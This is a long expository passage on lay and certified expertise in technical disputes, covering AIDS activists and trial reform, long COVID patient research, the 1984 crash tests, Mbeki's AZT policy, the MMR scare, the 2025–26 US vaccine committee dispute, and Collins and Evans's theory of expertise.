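Finally, activists took sides in an existing dispute among scientists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a specialist in trials at Yale, had described two views of what a trial is for. Some researchers wanted "fastidious" trials, with similar patients and few complications, because these give a clear answer quickly. Others wanted "pragmatic" trials, with the variety of patients that doctors see in practice. Activists and several government statisticians favoured the pragmatic view.

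The statistician Susan Ellenberg picked up a copy of ACT UP's criticisms of AIDS drug trials at a conference in Montreal in June 1989. She disagreed with much of the document but found some of its proposals so sensible that she wondered why researchers had not already adopted them. She later invited activists to join her working group of statisticians. Her colleague David Byar argued that patients could take other medicines during a trial without spoiling the comparison if researchers had assigned patients to groups at random, because users of those medicines would then tend to be spread across the groups.

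The activists changed their minds too. They had called for an end to placebo trials, but Byar insisted that a placebo trial was sometimes in the patients' own interest because it gave the quickest answer. By 1991 Eigo accepted placebos in short trials of important questions.

### What the reforms changed

Most of the reforms either gave patients drugs sooner or gave doctors better evidence. One reform of the first kind was the FDA's decision in July 1988 to let people import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. A year later Fauci backed the "parallel track", an idea that Eigo and other New York activists had developed. It let patients who could not join a trial, or lived too far from one, take a drug while it was still being tested. These measures helped people who had run out of options, but were not designed to show whether the drugs worked.

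Cooper's fear that wider access would leave the trials without participants proved exaggerated. Researchers finished the first large ddI trial even though patients could get the drug outside it, and Fauci later said that expanded access had not hampered anything.

Looser entry rules did more for the science. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles, one by Byar and other statisticians and one by a leading AIDS researcher, that called for broader entry criteria and more patient involvement in planning. Results from such trials apply to more of the people who will take the drug, although the AIDS researcher Paul Volberding pointed out that a varied group makes a trial less efficient. Little of this was new to specialists, and cancer researchers already followed many of the same practices. When colleagues told Byar that they knew it all before, he replied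 that they were not using it. The activists' main contribution was therefore pressure and practical knowledge, rather than a new theory of trials.

In at least one case, patients and their doctors produced the evidence themselves. Pentamidine, inhaled as a mist, seemed likely to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, the deadliest infection in people with AIDS. Government researchers rated it a high priority in February 1987 but did not start recruiting for a trial until June 1988. In May 1987 the activist Michael Callen asked Fauci to recommend the drug, and Fauci refused because there were no data. Callen's organisation in New York, in which people with AIDS helped to decide which trials to run and how, then tested it. So did a group of doctors in San Francisco, who compared three doses and gave nobody a placebo. In 1989 the FDA approved inhaled pentamidine for preventing the pneumonia based on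 the two studies, the first time it had relied solely on research from community clinics. Doctors took part, so this was not research by laypeople alone, but patients had pushed for it when the official programme was slow.

Activists gained their seats on the government's research committees after a demonstration at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990, at which police arrested 82 people. Each of the 22 members of a new group of community representatives received a seat on one of the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government's network of researchers. Participants in the network's trials also became more diverse. The share of new participants who were white fell from 82% in 1988 to 56% in 1994. The ratio of men to women fell from about thirteen to one to about five to one.

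### The dispute over surrogate markers

The boldest reform concerned what counts as evidence that a drug works. Trials that wait for patients to fall ill or die take years. Researchers can instead use a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for those outcomes, as when a heart drug is approved because it lowers blood pressure. For AIDS the obvious candidate was the CD4 count, the number of a type of white blood cell that HIV destroys. Activists in San Francisco pressed hard for it, and Delaney's group argued that the emergency justified acting on incomplete knowledge.

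Ellenberg explained why a low CD4 count could predict death and still be a poor surrogate. Patients with few CD4 cells die sooner, but a drug that raises the count will not necessarily make them live longer. It might fail to repair the damage that kills them, or do harm in some other way. Doctors had recently seen a similar problem in heart medicine, where certain drugs corrected irregular heartbeats, the accepted marker, but tripled the risk of death from sudden cardiac arrest.

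In February 1991 the FDA's advisory committee unanimously endorsed CD4 counts as a marker for drugs in the same family as AZT. The committee had seen a new analysis of the original AZT trial, in which patients whose counts rose did better than the rest. The same analysis showed that the rise could not account for all of AZT's benefit.

The committee recommended ddI in July 1991 by five votes to two, and fuller results later confirmed that the drug helped patients. In April 1992 it turned to ddC, another relative of AZT. By late 1991 as many as 10,000 people may have been taking ddC from underground laboratories. The committee's main evidence was a study of AZT and ddC together in 56 patients, in which CD4 counts rose by about 120 on the higher doses. The study had no control group, because its purpose was to find a safe dose. The committee voted eight to three to approve the combination,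 on condition that the manufacturer did further studies. The FDA called this "accelerated approval", and it closely followed a proposal by activists.

A larger trial reported its results in 1993. Serious illness or death occurred in 42% of patients on AZT alone, 43% on ddC alone and 39% on both, and the differences could have been due to chance. The combination had again raised CD4 counts the most. Margaret Fischl, who led the trial, emphasised a benefit among patients who had started with higher counts. Activists in the audience accused her of searching for a group in which the drugs had worked. Her team replied that it had chosen the groups before looking at the results, but the patients with higher counts had the fewest illnesses and deaths, which made the finding fragile. CD4 counts were therefore a poor guide to whether AZT with ddC helped patients, although they had been a good guide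 for ddI.

### The Concorde trial

Concorde, a trial in Britain, Ireland and France, tested whether people with HIV should take AZT before they had any symptoms. American researchers thought they had answered this in August 1989. In a trial called ACTG 019, they had stopped the placebo group early because twice as many people in it were progressing to AIDS. The FDA then extended its approval to everyone with HIV and fewer than 500 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre, which increased the drug's potential American market from about 50,000 people to more than 600,000. The European researchers looked at the same results, decided the long-term effect was still unknown, and continued their trial.

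Researchers assigned 877 people to take AZT immediately and 872 to take a placebo, then AZT if they developed symptoms. In April 1993 they reported that 92% of the immediate group and 93% of the deferred group had survived for three years. The groups did not differ significantly in progression to AIDS either, although early treatment had raised CD4 counts.

| Trial | Comparison | CD4 counts | Illness and death |
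|---|---|---|---|
| ACTG 019 | AZT or placebo, for 55 weeks on average | Higher on AZT | 33 people on placebo developed AIDS, 11 on the lower dose of AZT and 14 on the higher |
| Fischl's trial | AZT, ddC or both | Highest on both | 42%, 43% and 39% became seriously ill or died |
| Concorde | AZT immediately or after symptoms | Higher with immediate AZT | No significant difference over three years |

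The first and last rows are compatible because AZT delayed illness for a while, perhaps until the virus became resistant, and then the advantage disappeared. Volberding, who had led ACTG 019, followed its participants for longer and reached a similar conclusion in 1994.

Concorde's American critics stressed that 282 of the 872 people in the deferred group took AZT before they had symptoms, which was a weakness in the trial. The investigators had let participants with low counts choose the drug after ACTG 019 ended. The researchers still counted these people in the deferred group, as the rules of statistics require. By the reasoning used above for patients who shared pills, early use by about a third of the group should shrink a real benefit by about a third, but not remove it. The benefit could shrink more if the people who switched had the most to gain. Concorde is therefore unlikely to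 have missed a large improvement in survival, though it could have.

The Concorde trial compared early with late AZT treatment, so it could not overturn the evidence that the drug helped people who were already ill. In 1994 another trial found that giving AZT to pregnant women cut the share of babies who became infected from more than a quarter to 8%. South Africa's government would later resist this use of the drug.

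Lawrence Altman of the *New York Times* presented Concorde as a reason to doubt fast approval in general. Critics of the activists were conflating early AZT with drugs approved on the basis of surrogate markers. The FDA had approved early AZT because fewer people were developing AIDS. The mistake was to assume that a benefit seen over about a year would last. Activists shared some responsibility. Martin Hirsch, a member of the committee that oversaw ACTG 019, recalled that the public would have "strung up" the researchers if they had continued with the placebo. But the committee also had an ethical duty to the people in the trial, and many others shared Project Inform's and Burroughs Wellcome's enthusiasm for early treatment. Concorde was direct evidence against using CD4 counts as a surrogate marker, since higher counts had not led to longer lives.

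The Treatment Action Group, which had broken away from ACT UP in New York, argued in 1994 that the FDA's accelerated approval policy encouraged companies to make more drugs like AZT instead of better ones, and that some companies were neglecting the follow-up studies they were obliged to do. It wanted trials with as many as 5,000 patients for the next class of drugs, the protease inhibitors. Activists in San Francisco replied that people were dying and needed something to try. They organised support for the policy across the country, and the FDA kept it.

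The protease inhibitors gave both sides some support. The new drugs sharply reduced the amount of virus in the blood, which researchers had begun to measure and which Fauci thought was a fundamentally better marker than CD4 counts. In a trial of 1,090 patients with AIDS, 4.8% of those on the protease inhibitor ritonavir died, compared with 8.4% on a placebo. The case for speed was stronger when the drug was good and the marker was closer to the cause of the disease, but confirming that the drug saved lives still required a trial that counted deaths.

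### The activists and the people they spoke for

Researchers dealt with activists partly because they believed the activists represented people with AIDS, which was only partly true. A survey of 413 members of ACT UP in New York found that 80% were men, 78% were white and 35% had done some postgraduate study. Most did not have HIV. Michelle Roland, a prominent activist in San Francisco, later said that she had represented activists and never people with AIDS in general.

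As some activists became more expert, the gap between them and other members grew. New members at ACT UP's treatment meetings sat silently while the leaders exchanged acronyms. The San Francisco chapter split in 1990, ostensibly over whether to make decisions by consensus. Most observers thought the deeper disagreement was between members who wanted drugs as fast as possible, largely white men with HIV, and others who also wanted to fight inequality in health care. In New York, women in the movement struggled to get a single meeting with officials whom the men saw socially. The women proposed a six-month halt to meetings with officials, and most of the treatment specialists left to form the Treatment Action Group. Jason Heyman, who wanted the community representatives to discuss alternative treatments, recalled that a leading activist told him to leave the room.

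Expertise was only part of the reason the AIDS movement split. Other movements have split over race, sex and tactics, and this one was also losing its leaders to the disease. But expertise added a new inequality, because officials wanted to meet the activists who could follow the science. In *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Eric Feldman complains that Epstein often writes of "the AIDS movement" as if it were a single group and pays almost no attention to other countries. The complaint is fair, though Epstein's own chapters on the splits supply much of the evidence for it.

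### How patients identified long COVID

People with AIDS demanded a say in research that had already begun, whereas people who remained ill after COVID-19 in 2020 first had to convince doctors that there was something to investigate. In February 2020, a joint mission of the World Health Organization and China reported that patients with mild cases typically recovered in about two weeks. That spring, people who had been ill for much longer found one another on social media. Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had fallen ill in Italy, introduced "Long Covid" as a Twitter hashtag in May. *How and why patients made Long Covid* (Callard and Perego, 2021) describes how the term spread from patients to newspapers, doctors and health agencies within a few months.

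Members of an online support group, some of them trained in research, also began to collect data, and later called themselves the Patient-Led Research Collaborative. Their first report, *What Does COVID-19 Recovery Actually Look Like?*, appeared in May 2020 and covered 640 people. Only about a quarter had tested positive for the virus, and nearly half had never had a test. The group deliberately included people without a positive test because tests were scarce that spring, and a study limited to confirmed cases would have left out most of the people the group wanted to describe.

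*Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort* (Davis, Assaf and colleagues, 2021) reported the group's larger survey, of 3,762 people in 56 countries. It provided detailed evidence about an illness that official statistics hardly recorded. Respondents listed 203 symptoms. After six months the most common were fatigue, trouble with thinking and memory, and post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after physical or mental effort.

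The survey could not show how common the illness was, because the researchers recruited largely through support groups and social media, which attract people who are still unwell. About four in five respondents were women, and only 1,020 of the 3,762 had a positive test. More than 91% took over 35 weeks to recover or had not recovered, but this figure describes people who answered a survey about lasting illness, not everyone who caught the virus. The survey also had no comparison group, so the researchers could not tell which of the 203 symptoms the virus had caused.

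In *Persistence of somatic symptoms after COVID-19 in the Netherlands*, Ballering, van Zon and colleagues (2022) compared people who had had COVID-19 with similar people who had not, using repeated questionnaires from a large existing study of the Dutch population. Three to five months after infection, 21.4% of the infected group had at least one main symptom that was clearly worse than before, compared with 8.7% of the uninfected group over the same period. The virus probably explains the difference of 12.7 percentage points, or about one infected person in eight. The patients had been right that many people stay ill, but a count without a control group would have overstated the number by about two-thirds.

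Later work supported what patients had reported about exertion. Thaweethai, Jolley and colleagues (2023) studied 9,764 American adults and included post-exertional malaise among the 12 symptoms that best distinguished infected people from uninfected people. Appelman, Charlton and colleagues took muscle samples from 25 patients and 21 healthy people before and after hard exercise and found more damage in the patients (*Muscle abnormalities worsen after post-exertional malaise in long COVID*, 2024). That study was small, and researchers still disagree about what causes the illness.

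Patients now have a recognised role in long COVID research. They helped the World Health Organization write its definition of the condition in 2021, and they sit on committees of RECOVER, the American government's research programme, which began with $1.15 billion. Two members of the Patient-Led Research Collaborative and two other researchers wrote a widely read 2023 review in *Nature Reviews Microbiology*. The Collaborative has also run its own research fund, for which patients chose the projects. When RECOVER planned a trial of exercise, patients objected that it could harm people with post-exertional malaise. The programme's design offers those participants help with pacing, which means staying within the limits of their energy.

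Trials are still necessary for the reasons Richman gave in the 1980s. Some patients had reported that the antiviral drug Paxlovid relieved their symptoms. Geng, Bonilla and colleagues (2024) gave 155 people with long COVID either Paxlovid or a placebo for 15 days and found no significant difference between the groups. A longer course or different patients might still give a different result.

People with long COVID have had less political leverage than ACT UP did at its height, partly because many are too ill to demonstrate. In 2025 the American government abolished its advisory committee on long COVID, which was meant to give patients a voice, and closed the office that coordinated its work on the illness. At the start of 2026, patients had an established role in designing and publishing studies but little control over whether governments would keep funding them.

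## Crash tests, AZT in South Africa and the MMR vaccine

The Cumbrian farmers and the AIDS activists had knowledge that scientists needed. In other cases, people without relevant experience judged technical questions from what they had watched on television, read on the internet or noticed at home, and got them wrong. Collins and Evans use such cases to argue that only people with relevant expertise should judge the facts in a technical dispute.

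### Two filmed crashes

On 17 July 1984, on a disused railway in Leicestershire, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed an unmanned train at 100 miles per hour into a steel flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. According to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*, the train weighed 239 tons and millions of people watched the crash live. The crash wrecked the locomotive but hardly affected the flask. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020) reports that engineers had pressurised the 50-ton flask to 100 pounds per square inch, and that the pressure fell by only 0.29 pounds per square inch.

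The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, explained that the public had not wanted to take the experts' word and had asked for a demonstration. Collins and Pinch (2009), in *Crash!*, quote him as saying that if people were not convinced by this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, observe that the film leaves viewers with a lasting idea of what a "worst case" accident looks like.

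Specialists saw details that most viewers missed. The wagon under the flask had no wheels and some of the rails were missing, so there was less to hold the flask in place when the train struck it. In a rough calculation that ignores friction, if a 239-ton train sticks to a 50-ton flask that can slide freely, the two move on together at about 83 miles per hour. They keep 83% of the train's energy, and only 17% goes into crushing metal. If something had held the flask still, all the energy would have gone into crushing metal, about six times as much. The calculation does not show how the damage divides between the flask and the much softer locomotive.

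The flask may well have been as safe as Marshall believed, but the televised crash was weak evidence of that. The board's own engineers had better evidence. Over about four years they had run more than a hundred tests on models and components, and had dropped a full-sized flask. International rules require such flasks to survive a nine-metre fall onto an unyielding surface. The flask lands at only 30 miles per hour, but it has to absorb nearly all the energy itself.

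The second crash tested anti-misting kerosene, a jet fuel with an additive that stops it from breaking up into a fine, easily lit mist. Collins and Evans list the safety of this fuel among the technical decisions that concern the public. On 1 December 1984, the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA flew an empty airliner into the ground by remote control in California. The aircraft burst into flames and burned for more than an hour, and viewers concluded that the fuel had failed.

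Engineers had planted steel pylons in the ground to tear open the wings and release the fuel. Specialists noticed that the aircraft came down at the wrong angle and that a pylon cut into one of the engines, which exposed the fuel to a much fiercer source of ignition than the test was meant to include. Much of the fuel had not burned, and the fuel's defenders argued that ordinary kerosene would have done more damage. Nobody had crashed a similar aircraft with ordinary fuel, so this one crash, despite its fireball, could not prove them right or wrong.

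The train film made viewers too confident, while the aircraft film probably made them too pessimistic. Watching more carefully would not have corrected either mistake, because viewers needed to know how wagons, engines and burning fuel normally behave.

### AZT for pregnant women in South Africa

In the late 1990s about 70,000 South African babies a year caught HIV from their mothers. The American trial of 1994 had shown that AZT could prevent many of these infections, and South African officials planned pilot programmes in every province. In late 1998 the government shelved them, saying the money would do more good if spent on education to prevent infection. INGSA (2017), an international network for government science advice, describes the fight that followed between activists who demanded the drug and the ruling African National Congress, which refused to provide it because of the expense.

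On 28 October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason, telling the upper house of parliament that a large scientific literature contained claims that AZT was toxic enough to endanger health. He asked his health minister to investigate and urged members to read the literature on the internet.

Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, traced Mbeki's idea to a manuscript by Anthony Brink, a lawyer who called himself an "autodidact expert" on AZT. Brink told Weinel that he had not tried to cover the drug's benefits, only its risks. Mbeki also appears to have read websites run by people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. He met a few South African scientists shortly before the speech, but one of them told Weinel that Mbeki kept in touch only with those who thought AZT too toxic to use.

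AZT had serious side effects, but the patients who suffered them in the first trial were already ill and took much larger doses than pregnant women did later. The relevant question was whether the harm to mothers and babies outweighed the infections prevented. Weinel searched the peer-reviewed literature and found one paper that clearly said it did, published the month after Mbeki's speech. Brink's reply, *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*, accuses Weinel of treating AZT as incontestably safe. Weinel's argument does not need that assumption, because a drug can harm some people and still be much better than no drug.

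In a 2009 article in *Nature*, Collins conceded that Mbeki was right "in logic" when he said that nobody had proved the treatment beyond doubt and that some scientists called it a poison. He argued that sociologists had become very good at showing that doubt remains but were much worse at explaining why Mbeki was nevertheless "wrong for all practical purposes".

The government delayed treatment for years. According to Nattrass, an economist who has studied South African AIDS policy, the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, resisted giving drugs to pregnant women until the Constitutional Court forced her to in 2002, and resisted wider treatment for people with AIDS until a cabinet revolt in late 2003.

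### Estimating the harm

Weinel's estimate for infants supposes that a national programme would have halved the 70,000 infections a year, preventing 35,000 a year, or 105,000 over three years. This assumes that the drug would have reached every infected mother from the start. The halving is also optimistic for a country where many infected mothers breastfeed, because babies can catch HIV from breast milk. Trials among breastfeeding women in West Africa found reductions of a little under 40%. With a 40% reduction and a programme that reached two-thirds of mothers, the total would be 56,000. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard, who assumed that a programme would have grown gradually, estimated 35,000 avoidable infections between 2000 and 2005.

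The estimates of deaths mostly concern adults who went without combinations of HIV drugs, so they measure the effect of the government's whole AIDS policy, not only its decision on AZT. Bateman, in the *South African Medical Journal*, reported Nattrass's figure of 343,000 lives lost to delay. Nattrass compared what happened nationally between 1999 and 2007 with what would have happened if the whole country had provided the drugs at the same rate as the Western Cape, which defied national policy. The Western Cape was richer than most provinces and had better clinics, so others might not have matched its rate. Nattrass concluded that cost could not explain the delay. Chigwedere's team instead based its estimate on how many people South Africa could feasibly have treated, and arrived at 330,000 deaths. The agreement between the two figures is some reassurance, though both depend on a judgement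 about how fast a willing government could have provided treatment.

### Weinel's four criteria

Weinel wanted officials to have a way to tell whether scientists really disagree or somebody has created the appearance of disagreement. He begins with an invented example in which he wakes up believing that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer and sends out a press release. Newspapers report it, people with lung cancer remember eating kiwis, and campaigners demand a ban. A government that investigated every such claim would soon run out of money.

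He proposes four criteria, and calls a controversy counterfeit if it fails any of them.

*Conceptual continuity* requires a claim to fit with existing science as far as possible, even if it would overturn part of it. Mbeki's claim about AZT's toxicity meets this criterion, because toxicity is an ordinary subject of medical research. A book chapter that Tshabalala-Msimang sent to provincial health departments in 2000 does not, because it held that aliens, the CIA and the Illuminati had created HIV.

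The person who starts the controversy must have relevant expertise, gained either through contact with experts or, as with the Cumbrian farmers, through long practice. Mbeki did not meet this requirement, because he had no training in pharmacology and had mostly read papers on his own. Weinel calls what he had "primary source knowledge" and argues that it is not enough, because someone who only reads papers cannot tell which of them specialists take seriously.

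Somebody must have done constitutive work, which is research that supports the claim, such as an experiment, a theoretical paper or a systematic set of observations. People without qualifications can do this work, even outside scientific institutions.

The criterion of explicit argument requires that specialists still be arguing about the claim. Weinel's example is Joseph Weber, the physicist whose reported detection of gravitational waves other physicists had rejected in the 1970s. In the early 1990s Weber lobbied Congress against funding a much larger detector, on the grounds that his aluminium bars were just as sensitive. He was an expert and had published calculations and observations to support this claim, so he met the other three criteria. But his colleagues had dismissed the claim in the 1980s and stopped discussing it.

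The Weber case also shows how hard the last criterion is to apply. Physicists had rejected his claim in conversation at conferences, but almost nothing appeared in print until one of them published a refutation in 1992, largely for the benefit of politicians. A congressional aide who searched the journals before then would have found Weber's papers and almost no replies, and would have had to ask the physicists, whose judgement Weber disputed.

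Whether the AZT controversy meets the expertise criterion depends on who is treated as its originator. Mbeki did not invent the case against AZT. One of its best-known advocates was Peter Duesberg, a professor of molecular biology at Berkeley who had done respected work on viruses of the same family as HIV. If Duesberg started the controversy, it meets the expertise criterion but fails another, because specialists had long since stopped arguing about his views. The verdict is the same, but to reach it officials would have to know the state of the field, not just the president's education.

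A strict reading of constitutive work would also exclude some good advice. The Cumbrian farmers who warned that fenced sheep would lose condition had long experience but no systematic records. Weinel would probably count their experience as observation, but then it is less clear why worried parents' observations should not count too.

Weinel's criteria apply only to technical claims. They would give no grounds for criticising Mbeki if he had said only that he preferred to spend the money elsewhere, or that he did not want South Africa to depend on foreign drug companies. The government's argument in 1998 was of this kind, and voters and opposition politicians could dispute it without knowing any pharmacology. The claim about toxicity made the decision look like one that had to wait for more research.

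### MMR and autism

In 1988 British doctors began giving children MMR, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Andrew Wakefield, a specialist in adult bowel disease at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published a paper with 12 colleagues in *The Lancet* in February 1998. It described 12 children with bowel inflammation and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight reported that their child's behaviour had changed within two weeks of the vaccine.

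The paper stated, "We did not prove an association". At a press conference and in a video that the hospital released to broadcasters, Wakefield nevertheless questioned the vaccine's safety and suggested giving three separate vaccines instead. Weinel accepts that Wakefield knew enough to speak on the subject, but argues that the controversy fails for lack of constitutive work, because the paper did not support what he told the press. Weinel does not object to further research, but thinks the government was right not to change its vaccination policy in the meantime. Separate injections would also have carried a risk, since children could catch a disease while waiting for the vaccine against it.

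Parents often notice a change in their child before any doctor does, and some of these parents had struggled to get doctors to take their children's bowel pain seriously. Their reports were a reason to investigate. But a parent cannot see what would have happened without the vaccine. British children have their first MMR injection at about 13 months, near the age when signs of autism often appear.

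Suppose 500,000 children a year have the vaccine, and 1 in 1,000 of them, or 500, first show signs of autism in the following twelve months. If the vaccine has no effect, about 1 in 26 of those 500, or 19, will still show the first signs within two weeks of the injection. Over the ten years between the vaccine's introduction and Wakefield's paper, that adds up to about 190 children. A specialist clinic known to be interested in the vaccine could easily see eight of them.

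Relying on parents' memories is also a problem. In 2002, Nick Andrews and colleagues found that parents whose children were diagnosed with autism after the publicity about MMR were more likely than those whose children were diagnosed before it to say that the first signs appeared shortly after the vaccination.

Researchers could test whether MMR caused autism only by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues reported on all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998, of whom 82% had received MMR. The vaccinated children were 0.92 times as likely to have autism as the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues made the same comparison among 657,461 Danish children and found a ratio of 0.93, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.02. They also looked at children with an autistic brother or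 sister, in case the vaccine harmed only those already at risk, and found no increase among them either. In Yokohama, where doctors stopped using MMR in 1993, diagnoses of autism continued to rise.

These results came too late to prevent the fall in vaccination. In England the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday dropped from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04. Measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people need to be immune to prevent outbreaks. Confirmed cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.

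Ten of the paper's thirteen authors withdrew its suggestion of a link in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in February 2010, after the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found that the paper had misdescribed how the children came to the clinic and whether the research had ethical approval. The council also found that Wakefield had not disclosed money he received for work on a lawsuit against the vaccine's manufacturers, and struck him off the medical register that May. In 2011 the journalist Brian Deer reported in the *BMJ* that five of the twelve children had recorded developmental concerns before vaccination, although the paper had called all of them previously normal.

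Deer's findings expose a weakness in Weinel's third criterion. Wakefield failed it because he was more cautious in his paper than at his press conference. If he had made the same claim in the paper as he did to reporters, and supported it with the same unreliable case histories, an official applying the criterion in 1998 might have decided that he met it.

### The American vaccine committee

In the United States, critics of vaccines have since gained control of official advice. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer and long-standing opponent of many vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines, and its recommendations affect what insurers pay for. Kennedy said the dismissals were meant to restore public trust.

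The new members soon changed the advice. Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*, reported that they recommended against giving children under four a version of MMR that also covers chickenpox. In December they voted eight to three to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, without going through the committee.

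The CDC had also changed its website in November 2025 to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled the possibility out. Collins had examined the same argument in Mbeki's case. No study can exclude every possible effect, but Hviid's results are consistent with MMR increasing the risk of autism by about 2% at most.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Murphy, a federal judge, suspended the new childhood schedule and three of the committee's votes (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He found that Kennedy had replaced the members without the screening that had been usual for decades. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), Murphy reviewed the appointees' qualifications one by one and suspended 13 of 15. Like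 Weinel's second criterion, this approach assesses people without assessing whether their claims are true.

The government appealed on 29 April, but only against the suspension of the 13 members (Congressional Research Service, *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*, 2026). Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reported that at the hearing on 6 October the appeal court's chief judge, David Barron, thought Murphy had not explained what authorised him to block their appointments. The committee had not met since March.

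The suspension has its own drawbacks. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that official recommendations had stopped even as regulators approved a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. Medical societies have published their own advice, but IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quotes one of their leaders, Jason Goldman, calling this a "Band-Aid". In November the health department was still accepting nominations for new members, with a deadline of 31 December.

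### Who made the mistakes

Viewers drew the wrong conclusions from both crashes, but with the train, a senior scientist had encouraged them to. Marshall was a physicist, and his staff knew that the drop test was more demanding. The public had asked for a demonstration, and he gave them one that looked more conclusive than it was. Television made the same mistake easier in California because a fireball was more memorable than a tank of unburned fuel.

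In South Africa, President Mbeki made the main error. He had access to any expert in the country but chose to rely on a lawyer's manuscript and a handful of dissenters. Some had strong scientific credentials, which made their views look like one side of an unresolved debate. Most of the people who demanded the drug were not scientists either. The Treatment Action Campaign, a movement of people with HIV and their supporters, took the government to the Constitutional Court and won. The case is therefore evidence against letting a president overrule specialists, not against lay participation in general.

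A credentialed dissenter started the MMR scare, with help from a hospital that publicised his doubts and a journal that published his paper. The press then kept it going. Ian Hargreaves, Justin Lewis and Tammy Speers of Cardiff University found that 53% of people surveyed at the height of the coverage thought there was equal evidence on both sides, because both had received equal attention. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence supported the vaccine. Ministers kept to the right policy, though Tony Blair, then prime minister, did not help when he declined to say whether his baby son had been vaccinated. The parents who refused MMR were mistaken about the risk, but most had heard about it from a doctor rather than working it out from their own observations.

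Kennedy is mainly responsible in the American case. He had the legal power to choose advisers and, according to Murphy's findings, chose many who lacked the relevant experience. Some of his appointees were physicians, so a medical degree alone would not have been an adequate test.

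## Collins and Evans's theory of who counts as an expert

In the disputes over vaccines, a medical degree did not separate good advisers from bad ones, and the AIDS activists had useful advice without one. In 2002 Collins and Evans proposed a test meant to work for both cases. Under their test, a government choosing whom to hear on a technical question should ask who has relevant experience, rather than who has certificates or who is right.

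### From truth to experience

Collins and Evans begin by dividing the history of their own field into three waves, a division they admit is a caricature. In the first wave, during the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists mostly tried to explain why science was so successful. Scholars and the public assumed that scientific training gave people authority in their own field and often in others, so technical decisions came from the top down. The problem of legitimacy went unnoticed, and the problem of extension did not arise because almost nobody proposed to widen participation.

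The second wave began in the early 1970s and includes the research on gravitational waves and on the Cumbrian farmers. Its sociologists showed that scientists need more than experiments and theories to end a dispute, and that uncertified people sometimes know things that scientists need. These findings gave governments good reasons to consult more widely, which helped with the problem of legitimacy. But many sociologists now studied only how people win or lose the label "expert". This created the problem of extension, because it left them no grounds for saying that somebody does not deserve the label.

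Collins and Evans propose the third wave and want it to run alongside the second. Second-wave sociologists study how scientists reach agreement, and Collins and Evans add the question of how a government should decide before scientists agree.

Referees of the paper objected that nobody can tell who the experts were until a dispute is over. Collins and Evans call this the expert's regress, after the experimenter's regress, and reply that politicians have to choose advisers long before then. This reply shows why a test would be useful, but not that one exists. Collins and Evans (2019) gave a better answer in *Populism and Science*. Experts on an unsettled question disagree, so many of them must be wrong, and being an expert cannot mean being right. They define an expert as someone who has learned a practice within a community of practitioners, and whom the other members recognise as having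 learned it. By this definition Joseph Weber was an expert on gravitational wave detectors, though nearly all his colleagues thought his results were wrong.

Outsiders can usually find out fairly quickly who has this kind of experience. In a later summary of the theory, Collins and Evans note that it can take half a century or more to find out which decision was right. They recommend that governments aim instead for the "best" decision, meaning one that draws on the best experts available at the time.

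In 2002 Collins and Evans wrote that the most pressing work was still to stop certified experts from making pronouncements in secret, and they did not think the problem of extension was urgent in practice. But it bothered them that every second-wave analysis ended by recommending more public participation, and they considered it a strength of their theory that it sometimes recommends less.

### Why most scientists fall on the public's side

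Collins and Evans draw the line between specialists in the question at hand and everyone else, whereas people in the first wave drew it between scientists and the public. They justify this by looking at how scientists treat one another. A physicist who builds gravitational wave detectors has the same kind of degree as one who studies semiconductors, and no further certificate admits anyone to a core-set. Its members got there by spending years on relevant experiments or theories alongside others doing the same. Scientists therefore already go by experience when they decide whose opinion counts on a disputed result, and Collins and Evans see no reason to disregard experience in people without degrees.

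The farmers then count as experts, and most scientists count as members of the public. Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, compares areas of expertise to crevasses, "deep and narrow". Outside their own area, scientists learn about the natural world as everyone else does, from books, lectures and conversation.

Collins tested something like this by showing the film of the 1984 train crash to audiences of university staff and asking them to criticise it. Collins and Evans report that these audiences never noticed the visible features that Greenpeace's experts had pointed out, such as the missing wheels. They do not say how many people watched or what subjects the staff taught, so this evidence is only suggestive.

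Scientists are sometimes willing to work with specialists without formal qualifications. When the French researcher Jacques Benveniste claimed that water could keep a substance's biological effect after dilution had removed all of the substance, scientists brought in stage magicians to help judge the work. They may have done so because magicians know more than biologists about trickery, or because the magicians offered a quick and public way to dismiss an unwelcome claim without the slow work of disproving it. Collins and Evans suspect that scientists more often have the second motive, which they consider a neglect of duty.

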